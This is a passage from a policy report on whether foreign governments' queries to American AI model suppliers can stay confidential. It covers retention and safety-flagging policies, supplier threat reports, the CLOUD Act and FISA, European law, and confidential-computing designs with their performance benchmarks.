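The promise to delete has two exceptions, for text that Anthropic's safety systems have flagged and text that the law requires it to keep. Anthropic can keep flagged text for up to two years, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*. Anthropic's *Data retention policy* for its Slack app gives the same limit, and allows the company to keep the classifier's scores for up to seven years. If each of the ministry's 1,020 daily flags led to two years of storage, the company would eventually hold about 745,000 of the ministry's queries. These would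 be the ones that looked most like secret work, though nearly all would be innocent.

### Objections from regulated customers

Many customers had chosen Bedrock because it kept their queries from the model's developer. Queries to every earlier Claude model on the service had stayed inside AWS, and InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that Bedrock had passed many organisations' legal and security reviews because of this guarantee. Once Anthropic also handled the data, those organisations needed new contracts and a new legal basis for each use. One German user quoted by InfoQ called the change a "deal breaker", and a user with health data asked whether Anthropic would sign the agreement that American law requires before anyone shares patient records.

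AWS has addressed part of this complaint by keeping the data and the review in-house, but not the worry about American jurisdiction. Securosis raised that worry about Anthropic, and it applies equally to Amazon. Forrester went further and linked the 30 days to a White House order under which companies voluntarily share models with the government before release. The link is weak because the order concerns access to models, not to customers' queries. An American court order for stored logs is a more realistic danger.

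Even Microsoft, which sells Claude to its own customers, was reportedly concerned about what the retention terms meant for customer data and confidential information. The day after the launch, Reuters relayed a report by The Verge that the company was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms. A foreign ministry has at least as much to protect and fewer lawyers to review such terms.

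Anthropic later discussed the rule with more than 100 customers, including some in the public sector. Many regulated customers wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own people, since rules on legal privilege or unpublished financial information limit who may see the material. The problem is worse for state secrets, because an Anthropic or Amazon employee normally has no clearance from the recipient state, and even a careful internal approval process doesn't provide one.

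In September 2026, Anthropic partly relaxed its 30-day data retention rule. Its temporary zero-retention offer covers only eligible customers' internal applications and, on Bedrock, ends on 31 December 2026. The 30-day rule still applies to everyone else. Willing (2026) reported that the change followed customer pushback, but the article's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates it.

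### What OpenAI learned about Chinese state-linked users

OpenAI's threat reports show that a supplier can learn what people working for a foreign state ask its models, sometimes in detail. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Peer Review* described a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose users analysed documents, researched politicians and corrected the code of a social media monitoring tool. They also had ChatGPT write sales pitches for the tool. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Finds Evidence AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT*, the users claimed in these pitches that the tool had sent live reports on protests in the West to the Chinese security services.

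By June, OpenAI had disrupted ten operations in three months, four of them probably Chinese. One of those four had used ChatGPT to write its internal documents, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). In October, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) described people apparently linked to Chinese government bodies who wanted help with profiling, software development and office work. One asked for project plans for a "probe" that would search X, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms for political, ethnic or religious content. The client was allegedly a government, according to Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project*. The Washington Times (2025) adds that others asked for help monitoring online and offline traffic on a large scale.

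OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two more groups of banned accounts that probably came from China. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. The operators asked ChatGPT for code to log in to many social media accounts automatically. They also had it polish their work reports, which revealed how they tried to avoid detection.

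These cases are good evidence for monitoring. Correcting code and polishing reports are very common uses of ChatGPT, and a count of queries would not have distinguished these users from any other office. OpenAI recognised the purpose because the users had written it down, in a pitch to a client or a report on their work. The evidence is limited because a more careful official would leave the purpose out. In the February and October cases, the surveillance tools did not run on OpenAI's models, so the company saw the paperwork but not the surveillance itself. The total of ten disrupted operations also does not show how many the company missed.

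A recipient state can read the same reports as a warning. An American company examined text that it believed came from people working for a foreign government and published a summary. Outsiders don't have the logs, so they can't check the company's conclusions, which are often hedged with words like "likely" and "apparently". OpenAI also uses some of these reports to promote "democratic AI", and the October report refers to the company's advice to the White House on AI policy. Even a friendly government might wonder what would happen to its own queries if relations with Washington worsened.

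The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI. Neowin describes the users behind the "probe" as connecting from China through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. A ministry with a negotiated contract and zero data retention is in a very different position. But whatever the contract promises, a company that stores the text and can decrypt it can read both a ministry's draft speech and a pitch for a surveillance tool.

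### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft has cut off a state customer and says it did so without reading any of the customer's data. In a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call, the Guardian reported on 6 August 2025 that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls intercepted from civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced that an outside law firm, Covington & Burling, would conduct a formal review with technical consultants, and noted that its standard terms forbid this type of use.

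Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military once that year. It interviewed dozens of employees, reviewed internal documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Ynet's *Microsoft aided Israel’s hostage rescue, denies tech used to harm civilians* reports that the company also admitted it could not fully track use on customers' private servers.

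On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services, including cloud storage and AI subscriptions, to a unit of Israel's defence ministry (*Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, 2025). He didn't name the unit, but GeekWire and others identified it as Unit 8200. Smith said Microsoft had never accessed the ministry's content, according to JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations*. The reviewers had instead used the company's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. From these they learned how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. These findings supported "elements" of the Guardian's account.

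The records were enough for Microsoft to act, partly because a company needs much less proof to stop selling a service than a court needs to convict someone. But the essential fact, what the stored files contained, came from the journalists' sources. A supplier can't tell from a large storage bill in the Netherlands whether a defence ministry is keeping intercepted calls or satellite images, so without the press reports Microsoft would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

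It's also unclear how much the cut-off achieved. The Israeli military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the work from moving to one of them. In the same story, carried by SecurityWeek, an Israeli security official said the decision had not damaged the military's operational capabilities, though officials have a motive to say that whether or not it is true. Still, a supplier that doesn't read content will find it hard to tell whether a forbidden use has stopped or moved.

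### What metadata can and cannot establish

Records other than the text of queries are good for showing who used a service, when and how heavily, but they seldom show why unless somebody wrote the reason down. The emails and internal documents that Microsoft searched are more than metadata in the strict sense, because the people who wrote them may have described the customer's plans.

| Record | What it can help to show | What it leaves open |
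|---|---|---|
| Times of use | The users' likely time zone and working hours | Which country they are in |
| Storage and computing bills | The size of an operation and where its data sits | What the files contain |
| Login locations | A stolen account, or use from a forbidden country | The real location of anyone behind a VPN |
| Contracts, emails and messages | The purpose, if somebody wrote it down | Whatever the customer never told the supplier |

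The accounts in OpenAI's *Peer Review* case were active during business hours in mainland China. That fits an office in China, but Singapore, Manila and Perth are in the same time zone. OpenAI treated the timing as one sign among several, and the content of the requests made the case much stronger.

Metadata works best when the rule concerns what it records. A supplier can enforce a limit on volume, a ban on use from certain countries or a contract for named offices without reading any content. It can also notice a large operation. If the slogan about a million calls an hour were literally true and each call lasted one minute at ordinary telephone quality, Unit 8200 would have added more than 11 terabytes a day. By contrast, the interior ministry's 20 queries might total less than one megabyte and make up 0.002% of its daily traffic.

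A false suspicion based on metadata is also awkward to dispel. Suppose the ministry's traffic triples in the week before an election because officials are translating ballot instructions into nine languages. A supplier that has just read about a crackdown on journalists may suspect something worse, and the ministry could prove its innocence most quickly by showing the supplier its queries.

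## What can the supplier's government force it to hand over?

The American government can force an American company to hand over any of the ministry's queries that the company has kept and can read, wherever it stores them. The government needs a warrant from a judge to get them as evidence of a crime, but much less to get them as foreign intelligence. Another country's interior ministry is an obvious intelligence target.

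### The CLOUD Act

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, grew out of a dispute over emails stored in Dublin. American prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for the emails, Microsoft refused, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that such warrants did not reach data stored abroad. Congress changed the law in 2018, before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

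The central provision, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *18 U.S.C. § 2713*, applies when American law requires providers of communication or remote computing services to disclose data. They must include any data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is "located within or outside of the United States". Swire (2020) explains in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* that the provider's control over the data replaced the data's location as the deciding factor.

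American courts disagree about what counts as control over data. Some ask whether the company has a legal right to obtain the data, and others ask whether it could obtain the data in practice. An American parent company usually meets either test for data held by a wholly owned subsidiary. Control is less certain when an independent local firm runs the machines. The Act also covers some foreign companies. According to Microsoft's customer leaflet *The CLOUD Act*, it can reach any provider with "minimum" contacts with the American economy, including a foreign one that merely offers its services there over the internet.

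AI models fit the statute's wording fairly well, though Congress didn't have them in mind. A remote computing service offers computer storage or processing to the public, which is roughly what a rented model does. A supplier could argue that a system it built for a single government isn't offered to the public. Prosecutors could then try an ordinary grand jury subpoena, which also covers documents that a company controls abroad.

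The Act extended the reach of existing orders but didn't create a new kind of order. Investigators can get a subscriber's name and address with a subpoena, but to get the content of queries they need a warrant, which is much harder to obtain. They must convince a judge that a crime has probably occurred and that the account holds evidence of it. Prosecutors therefore can't demand the ministry's queries just to see what it is working on. But the ministry doesn't have to be a suspect. If an American company had bribed one of its officials, the official's queries about the contract could be evidence, and investigators often collect a whole account and then search it for the relevant parts.

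The statute gives a provider only a narrow ground for objecting that disclosure would break foreign law. The customer must be neither an American nor a resident of the United States, and the foreign law must be that of a "qualifying" government, one with an executive agreement under the Act. The provider has 14 days to object, and the judge can still enforce the warrant after weighing the interests on both sides. Only Britain and Australia have agreements in force, so a provider can't use this procedure for a German or Brazilian ministry. Microsoft points out that providers can also invoke comity, an older doctrine of courtesy between states, but comity leaves the judge a great deal of discretion.

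The two agreements mainly let British and Australian investigators send orders directly to American companies. Microsoft received between 500 and 999 British orders for content this way in the first half of 2025, according to its *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*. The agreements cover only serious crime, and neither side may use them to target the other's residents. These limits don't protect a British ministry from an American warrant served on an American company, because such a warrant doesn't depend on the agreement.

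US courts can forbid a provider to tell its customer about a warrant, but the CLOUD Act lets the provider alert a government that has a qualifying agreement with the United States, as Britain does, when someone seeks the content of that government's nationals or residents. It isn't certain that a ministry itself counts as a national or resident. Israel, which has no such agreement, reportedly tried to get the same warning through coded payments in its Nimbus contract.

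The Act does not require anyone to decrypt data. Its only provision on decryption bars the executive agreements from requiring companies to be able to decrypt data or preventing them from decrypting it. Computer Weekly's *Is cloud data sovereignty all just a case of ‘Trust me, bro’?* explains that a company must hand over what it has but need not break encryption if it lacks the keys. Prosecutors could still try other laws. In 2016 the FBI used the All Writs Act of 1789 to get an order that Apple write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but withdrew before a higher court could rule on it.

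### What a warrant would find

If the supplier or its cloud partner stores the ministry's queries in plaintext, a warrant can compel it to hand over all of them. With a 30-day log, that is up to 30 million queries, plus any older ones that the safety systems have flagged. The promise to delete queries after 30 days offers little protection once investigators know what they want, because they can send a preservation request while they apply for the warrant. The request obliges the company to keep existing records for 90 days, and investigators can renew it once.

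If only the customer holds the encryption keys, the cloud company can produce only encrypted text and metadata. But many products sold as "customer-managed" keep the key in the company's own key service, which unlocks the data whenever the software needs it. The ministry can cut off that access later, but if the company can use the key when the warrant arrives, it can probably produce the plaintext. The supplier can also give a court any flagged query in its stored safety logs that its reviewers can open without asking the ministry.

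Even if the ministry keeps the encryption key on its own premises, the key protects only the stored copy of its data. The plaintext that the model processes is unprotected unless the supplier also uses protected hardware.

If the company never stored the queries, investigators can't get their content with a warrant for stored data. They could still get the account details, times and volumes, and perhaps the classifiers' scores. Even without the text of a question, a score could reveal that someone at the ministry asked about explosives on a certain evening. Wiretap orders can capture future messages in transit, but American courts issue them for crimes listed in the wiretap statute and mainly for interception inside the United States.

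A lawsuit against OpenAI showed the difference between deleting data and never storing it. The New York Times had sued for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI had told users it erased deleted chats within 30 days, but now had to keep them indefinitely. The order covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT and ordinary business use through the API, the interface that lets customers' software query the models.

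OpenAI told customers with zero data retention that the order didn't affect them, because it had no logs of their queries to keep. The order also didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but the court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers' lawyers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

The case is good evidence that zero retention protects customers, since those who had it were spared and those who relied on a deletion schedule were not. It doesn't rule out a court ordering a supplier to start logging. The newspapers wanted evidence from a huge number of users and had little need for any one customer's traffic, whereas an intelligence agency interested in one ministry would want that ministry's traffic and have little need for anyone else's.

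### Foreign intelligence law

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government order American providers to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The government doesn't have to suspect a target of a crime or get a court order for each one. Once a year, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves certifications that set out what the agencies may collect and under what procedures, and the agencies then choose their own targets. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The Restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

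A foreign ministry fits the definitions closely. In the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, a target can be a person, a group or a "foreign power", and foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that relates to the conduct of American foreign affairs. Mondaq's *Congress again approaches deadline for extending FISA 702 authorities* lists "foreign governments" among the categories of collection that the court has approved. A draft negotiating position that a ministry official pastes into a chatbot to improve the English would count as foreign intelligence and fall within that category.

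AI suppliers very probably have to cooperate. In 2024, Congress extended this duty to service providers with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. Agencies select an account by an identifier such as an email address, and they can collect new material as it arrives. Zero retention is weaker protection here than against a warrant, because the government can ask the company to copy future queries before it deletes them.

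It is unclear how far a company must go to help. Computer Weekly argues that an order for technical assistance could require a provider to send its customers a software update containing a back door, which a local operator would have little chance of finding. No public case shows a cloud company being made to do this, but because the orders are secret, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

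Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, when Congress failed to renew it. Little has changed so far because orders already in force continue until their own expiry dates (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, so collection can continue until March 2027. Providers could refuse to comply and argue that the law behind the orders is gone, but Yahoo tried this during a similar gap in 2008 and lost. People on all sides of the debate expect a new challenge to fail too (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026).

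Congress may soon revive the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress arrives, while Senator Ron Wyden and other critics demand reforms first. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

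A recipient state has little to gain from this debate. The main proposed reform would require officials to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications, but they could still search for a foreign ministry's communications without one.

Even if Section 702 lapsed permanently, the agencies could still target the ministry. They would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would be hard to show for many of the 349,823 targets, such as a foreign businessman whose contacts interest the agencies. It would be easy to show for a ministry, because FISA defines a foreign government and any of its components as a foreign power. The government would also have to show that the ministry uses the account, which the supplier's billing records would establish.

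Executive Order 12333 covers spying that doesn't need a provider's help. It governs most of what the National Security Agency (NSA) collects overseas, and the Cato Institute (2026) noted that the lapse of Section 702 doesn't affect it. No court approves the individual targets. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA and its British partner had been copying traffic from the private cables between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad. Keeping a server in Europe doesn't hinder this kind of collection and may make it legally simpler.

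But the order gives agencies no power over companies, and Microsoft says it would refuse a request under it to hand over personal data voluntarily. Since the companies now encrypt those cables, an agency that taps one should get mostly metadata. To read the ministry's queries, the agency would have to break into a machine that holds them in plaintext. An official's laptop, which is at risk whichever AI supplier the ministry chooses, may be an easier target than a hyperscale data centre.

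### How often governments demand the data

Published figures suggest that American police and prosecutors rarely obtain foreign organisations' data from cloud companies. In the second half of 2025, law enforcement agencies worldwide sent Microsoft 190 requests for data belonging to business, government and educational customers. Microsoft handed over content in 45 cases, 31 of them to American authorities. Three of the customers were outside the United States and stored their data abroad, and one of those three was in the EU or a neighbouring free-trade country. None of the content came from such customers' data in Azure, the cloud through which Microsoft rents out AI models.

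The numbers in earlier reports were also small. Microsoft reported one such foreign customer in the first half of 2024 and five in the first half of 2025. The only one of those five in the EU was a contractor for the US government.

OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users but received only 75 requests from investigators for users' content in the second half of 2025. It disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts.

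Microsoft uses its figures to argue that the fear of the CLOUD Act is exaggerated. It calculates in a leaflet that disclosures of foreign organisations' content make up 0.008% of all the demands it receives, and says none involved a public-sector customer. The percentage is a poor measure because nearly all the demands concern private accounts such as Outlook and Xbox. At about 55,000 demands a year, it amounts to four or five disclosures, and the eight customers in the 2025 reports are above that average. The absence of public-sector customers is much better evidence. Prosecutors can more easily get a friendly government's papers by asking that government, and a warrant against an allied ministry would cause a diplomatic row if it became public.

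A customer might not learn of a demand for its data, because the supplier can be ordered to keep it secret. In the second half of 2025, 32% of the US legal demands Microsoft received came with secrecy orders. Microsoft always tries to send investigators to the customer first, and it challenges secrecy orders it considers unjustified.

The figures for intelligence orders are far less informative. Companies may publish them only in wide bands and after a delay. For the first half of 2025, Microsoft reported between 0 and 499 FISA orders for content, affecting between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts. These could all be private email accounts, or hundreds could belong to ministries, and the law forbids Microsoft to say which. Microsoft promises to challenge any government's demand for a foreign public body's data, but outsiders would probably never learn whether it had challenged an order or won.

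The fear seems exaggerated for criminal warrants, because the legal test is demanding and few recorded cases involve foreign organisations, with none known to involve a government body. It is more reasonable for intelligence collection. The US government told Congress that more than 60% of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702, and some of that information very likely comes from foreign ministries. A careful ministry should assume that an American agency could lawfully obtain any query that an American company can read, and decide which queries it would mind an agency seeing.

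In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without France's consent. He answered under oath that he could not, though he added that this had never happened. His answer accurately described the law, and an honest executive of any other American cloud company would have had to answer the same way. Kunert (2025), in *Microsoft exec admits it 'cannot guarantee' data sovereignty*, treated the answer as an admission, and French politicians have quoted it ever since.

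### European laws that forbid disclosure

European law, by contrast, limits compliance with foreign orders for personal data. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A company may still be able to send the data abroad on the regulation's other grounds, but these are narrow. A company that breaks the transfer rules can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

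Article 48 protects only personal data, so it doesn't cover some of the most sensitive material in a ministry's queries, such as a draft budget or the floor plan of a prison. Police work falls mostly under a separate EU directive, and national security remains each member state's own responsibility. The regulation therefore gives routine files about citizens much stronger protection than state secrets.

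The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, fills part of the gap. Article 32 requires cloud providers to take adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with European law. If no international agreement covers the order, a provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires orders to be specific and proportionate, and a court there can review the provider's objections and take account of the interests that European law protects. The provider must hand over as little as possible, and it must tell the customer first unless secrecy is needed for a criminal investigation.

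An American warrant could meet many of these conditions, since a judge has approved it and the provider can contest it. A secret Section 702 order would be less likely to meet them, because the court approves the programme but not the individual targets.

In a 1987 case about the French aircraft maker Aérospatiale, the US Supreme Court decided that a foreign law against disclosure doesn't take away an American court's power to order it. The judge weighs the foreign interest against the American one, and the company may have to break one country's law to obey the other's. According to Computer Weekly, no large cloud company is known to have protected a foreigner's data stored abroad by permanently defying a final American order.

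The European rules are still useful. They give a supplier an argument in an American court. They also give it a reason to build systems in which it can't read its customers' data, because then it doesn't have to choose between breaking American law and breaking European law.

### State immunity and data embassies

Governments have legal protections that ordinary customers lack, but these fit cloud services badly. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act generally shields foreign states from lawsuits in American courts, with an exception for commercial activity. A warrant served on Microsoft for a foreign ministry's data is not a lawsuit against the ministry. The ministry would have to claim immunity for the data in court, which it can do only if it knows about the warrant. The Supreme Court held in 2023, in a case about the Turkish state bank Halkbank, that the Act doesn't cover criminal cases,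 though common-law immunity may still apply in them.

Diplomatic papers are better protected. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, an embassy's archives are "inviolable at any time and wherever they may be". An embassy could argue that its queries remain part of its archives even when they are stored in a supplier's log. The interior ministry can't easily use this argument, because the convention covers diplomatic missions and not ministries at home. The convention hasn't stopped espionage either. In 2013, Der Spiegel reported, citing Snowden's documents, that the NSA had bugged the EU's offices in Washington.

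Estonia negotiated firmer protection for the copies of important state databases, such as its population and land registers, that it keeps in a data centre in Luxembourg. The copies are meant to keep the state working after an invasion or a major cyberattack. A 2017 agreement gives this "data embassy" protections modelled on those of a real embassy. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission, and the data and equipment are immune from search and seizure.

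Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg works because Luxembourg has promised not to seize the servers and Estonia controls the systems on them. It would protect AI queries less well. If Estonia installed an American company's model there and the company could still access the logs from the United States, an American court could order the company to produce them. Luxembourg's promise binds only Luxembourg, so a data embassy for an American frontier model would need the same promise from the United States.

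### Chinese and European suppliers

A ministry that switches to a Chinese supplier's hosted service faces broader government powers with fewer checks. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work and to keep what they learn about it secret. The Data Security Law of 2021 adds a duty to cooperate when security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. The agencies must follow an approval procedure but don't need an independent court's consent. Chinese officials deny that the law obliges companies to spy abroad. Chinese suppliers don't publish figures comparable to Microsoft's, so outsiders can't tell how often the agencies use these powers.

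China has its own version of Article 48. Companies may not give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official permission. This would protect the ministry's queries from an American prosecutor, but few interior ministries would be comfortable accepting exposure to the Chinese government in exchange.

How a state accesses a model matters more than the supplier's nationality. DeepSeek's app sends queries to servers in China, and in early 2025 Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices. A ministry that downloads DeepSeek's published weights and runs them on its own computers sends nothing to China, so the company has no queries to hand over.

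European suppliers can also be forced to hand over data. Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have allowed investigators in one member state to order data directly from a provider in another, wherever the provider stores it. If a Brazilian ministry rents a model from the French company Mistral, a European prosecutor could therefore request the ministry's queries. An American prosecutor could request them too if Mistral does enough business in the United States.

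## Can confidential computing hide queries from the host?

Confidential computing can hide the ministry's queries from the cloud company's staff, and it can leave the company with nothing readable to give a court. It offers much less protection if the company attacks its own machines, and a government with power over the company may be able to force it to do so.

Ordinary encryption protects a query on the network and on disk, but the server has to decrypt it to compute an answer. Computer Weekly asked the big American cloud companies how they process data that they say they cannot read. The companies stressed encrypted storage and customer-held keys, neither of which protects data during processing. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The hardware keeps the machine's operator from reading the memory, and the customer can check this remotely before sending anything.

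### How a sealed query works

Suppose the interior ministry rents a model that runs on a server with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. One query then goes through these steps:

1. The cloud company starts the inference program inside an enclave, a protected area of the machine. Intel's current version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the operating system and the hypervisor never hold. The GPU starts in a confidential mode that shuts the host out of its memory, and the two chips encrypt what they send each other.
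2. As the software loads, the hardware measures it. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the program.
3. The processor puts the fingerprints into an attestation report, along with a public key that the enclave has just created, and signs the report. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The GPU produces a signed report of its own.
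4. The ministry's computer checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with a published list of approved builds. If they don't match, it sends nothing.
5. If they match, the ministry's computer uses the enclave's public key to set up a session key, which only it and the enclave can use, and encrypts the query with that.
6. The enclave decrypts the query and the model computes the answer, all inside the protected memory.
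7. The enclave encrypts the answer, sends it back and, if the program is well designed, erases both.

Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), a Stanford team, built a chat service of this kind with an Nvidia H100 and describe it in *Mind the Trust Gap*. Apple's version adds a public log of software releases. A user's device gives the key to its request only to servers whose fingerprints match a release in that log, according to Apple's original description, which ComputerBase reproduces.

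The ministry's trust depends mostly on the fourth step. A valid report shows which program is running, but a program that copied every query to Virginia would get an equally valid signature, so somebody has to read the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend opening the code to everyone involved and making the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. The ministry could then compile the program itself and compare fingerprints. Publishing the code wouldn't reveal the supplier's model, because the program only loads and runs weights that arrive separately.

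The ministry also has to decide who checks the signatures. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says the company's sealed service uses Intel Trust Authority, and describes it as an independent attestation service. It is independent of Cohere and the cloud company, but it belongs to Intel, which may also have made the processor.

### Hiding the weights from the customer

The same hardware can protect the supplier from the ministry. The supplier encrypts its weights and keeps the key on its own server. To get the key, an enclave must present an attestation report, and the server releases the key only if the fingerprints in the report match a build the supplier has approved. The weights are then readable only inside the enclave.

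NVIDIA has published a reference design that uses confidential computing for models run on a customer's own premises. The customer never sees unencrypted weights, and the model provider sees no queries, answers or usage records unless the customer allows it. In theory, this protects both sides' secrets even though they sit unencrypted in the same memory, because neither side can read that memory.

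But the supplier then cannot see what the model is used for, unless the approved program checks for forbidden uses, for example with a safety classifier.

### Systems in use

Apple and Google already run sealed inference for phone users. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. It originally ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. In 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced an extension to Google's cloud, with Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors using TDX, and Google's Titan security chip.

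That extension is the closest existing model for what a ministry needs, because the company that promises confidentiality doesn't own the building. Apple therefore added protections beyond the standard hardware:

- It keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the system, to which entries can be added but not removed, so that nobody can quietly slip in a doctored server.
- For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers.
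- It promises to publish all the software for inspection and to give outside researchers access to live machines in a research mode.

Apple was phasing in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), an Ernst & Young audit, examined the company's controls over how it provisions Private Cloud Compute, but the audit period ended on 30 April.

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run Gemini models for Pixel phone features, such as summarising voice recordings (Google, *Private AI Compute*). Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes AMD enclaves connected to Google's own AI chips (TPUs). Google publishes fingerprints of the server software before that software handles any traffic. At launch, outside experts could not inspect the attestation evidence themselves, but Google planned to allow this in later versions.

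Google paid the security firm NCC Group to review the system, which took ten consultants a combined 100 working days. The resulting report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue administrator, but that Google could expose the data if "as a whole organization" it decided to. A central Google system checks the attestation reports and issues passes to the servers, so Google could issue a false pass to an altered server that copies queries. The reviewers considered some power of this kind unavoidable. The protection against rogue administrators is a good result for a phone owner worried about a nosy engineer, but Google's remaining power is a serious weakness for a foreign ministry, because a court or an intelligence agency addresses its orders to the company as a whole.

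Government customers have fewer choices. Cohere sells organisations a sealed version of its model service, and its client software will not connect if attestation detects altered code. *OpenPcc* (2026) offers an open design for ordinary server hardware, and a ministry could use that design with an open-weight model. Anthropic has published a design with Pattern Labs, and OpenAI has a team working on private infrastructure. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team, calls the field "an open area of exploration". A sealed service that stored nothing would conflict with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule.

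### The cost in speed and money

Confidential computing slows a model down by 1% to 40%, depending mainly on the software. The delay comes from encrypting the traffic between chips and the commands the CPU sends to the GPU, while the GPU's arithmetic runs at full speed.

Two benchmarks show the range. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two fairly small models on one GPU for Anonym, a Mozilla company. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested larger models on the newer B200. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor that benefits from low numbers, but they also report unfavorable results. Output is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time.

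| Hardware | Model | Loss of output with protection on |
|---|---|---|
| One Nvidia H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| One Nvidia H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% |
| Four Nvidia B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | About 1.5% |
| Eight Nvidia B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |
| One Nvidia B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 35–39% |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the protected machine's output instead of the ordinary machine's. A ministry can use these larger figures to budget for the extra capacity it would need to serve the same traffic. Users would also notice the first token arriving 22% later on Mistral-7B and 28% later on Qwen3.

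Better software removes most of the 35–39% loss. After Asad and Grunseid applied patches that keep the GPU from waiting for each encrypted transfer, the loss on a single GPU fell below 1%. These patches were not yet standard in the common serving programs, so a ministry should ask a vendor which version it runs. The loss is also smaller for longer answers. On eight B200s it was about 14% for answers of roughly 200 words and about 3% for 1,500 words. *EnclaveX* (2026) found a similar pattern on Nvidia's H200, where the overhead was high for small inputs and batches and shrank as they grew.

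Doing without a GPU is not a practical way for a ministry to save money, because the model responds much more slowly. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter model took 11 seconds per request on a protected Intel processor, compared with 0.4 seconds on a protected Nvidia H20 GPU.

The price of confidential computing is harder to establish than its effect on speed. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that at least two American cloud companies offer it in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa, but that the premium can be prohibitive in some markets. The paper proposes that an American export programme pay part of the premium for sensitive work, such as in health and defence. A well-tuned system loses too little speed to explain a prohibitive premium,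 so most of it probably reflects other factors, such as scarce hardware, dedicated machines or what vendors think they can charge.

### Attacks by the host

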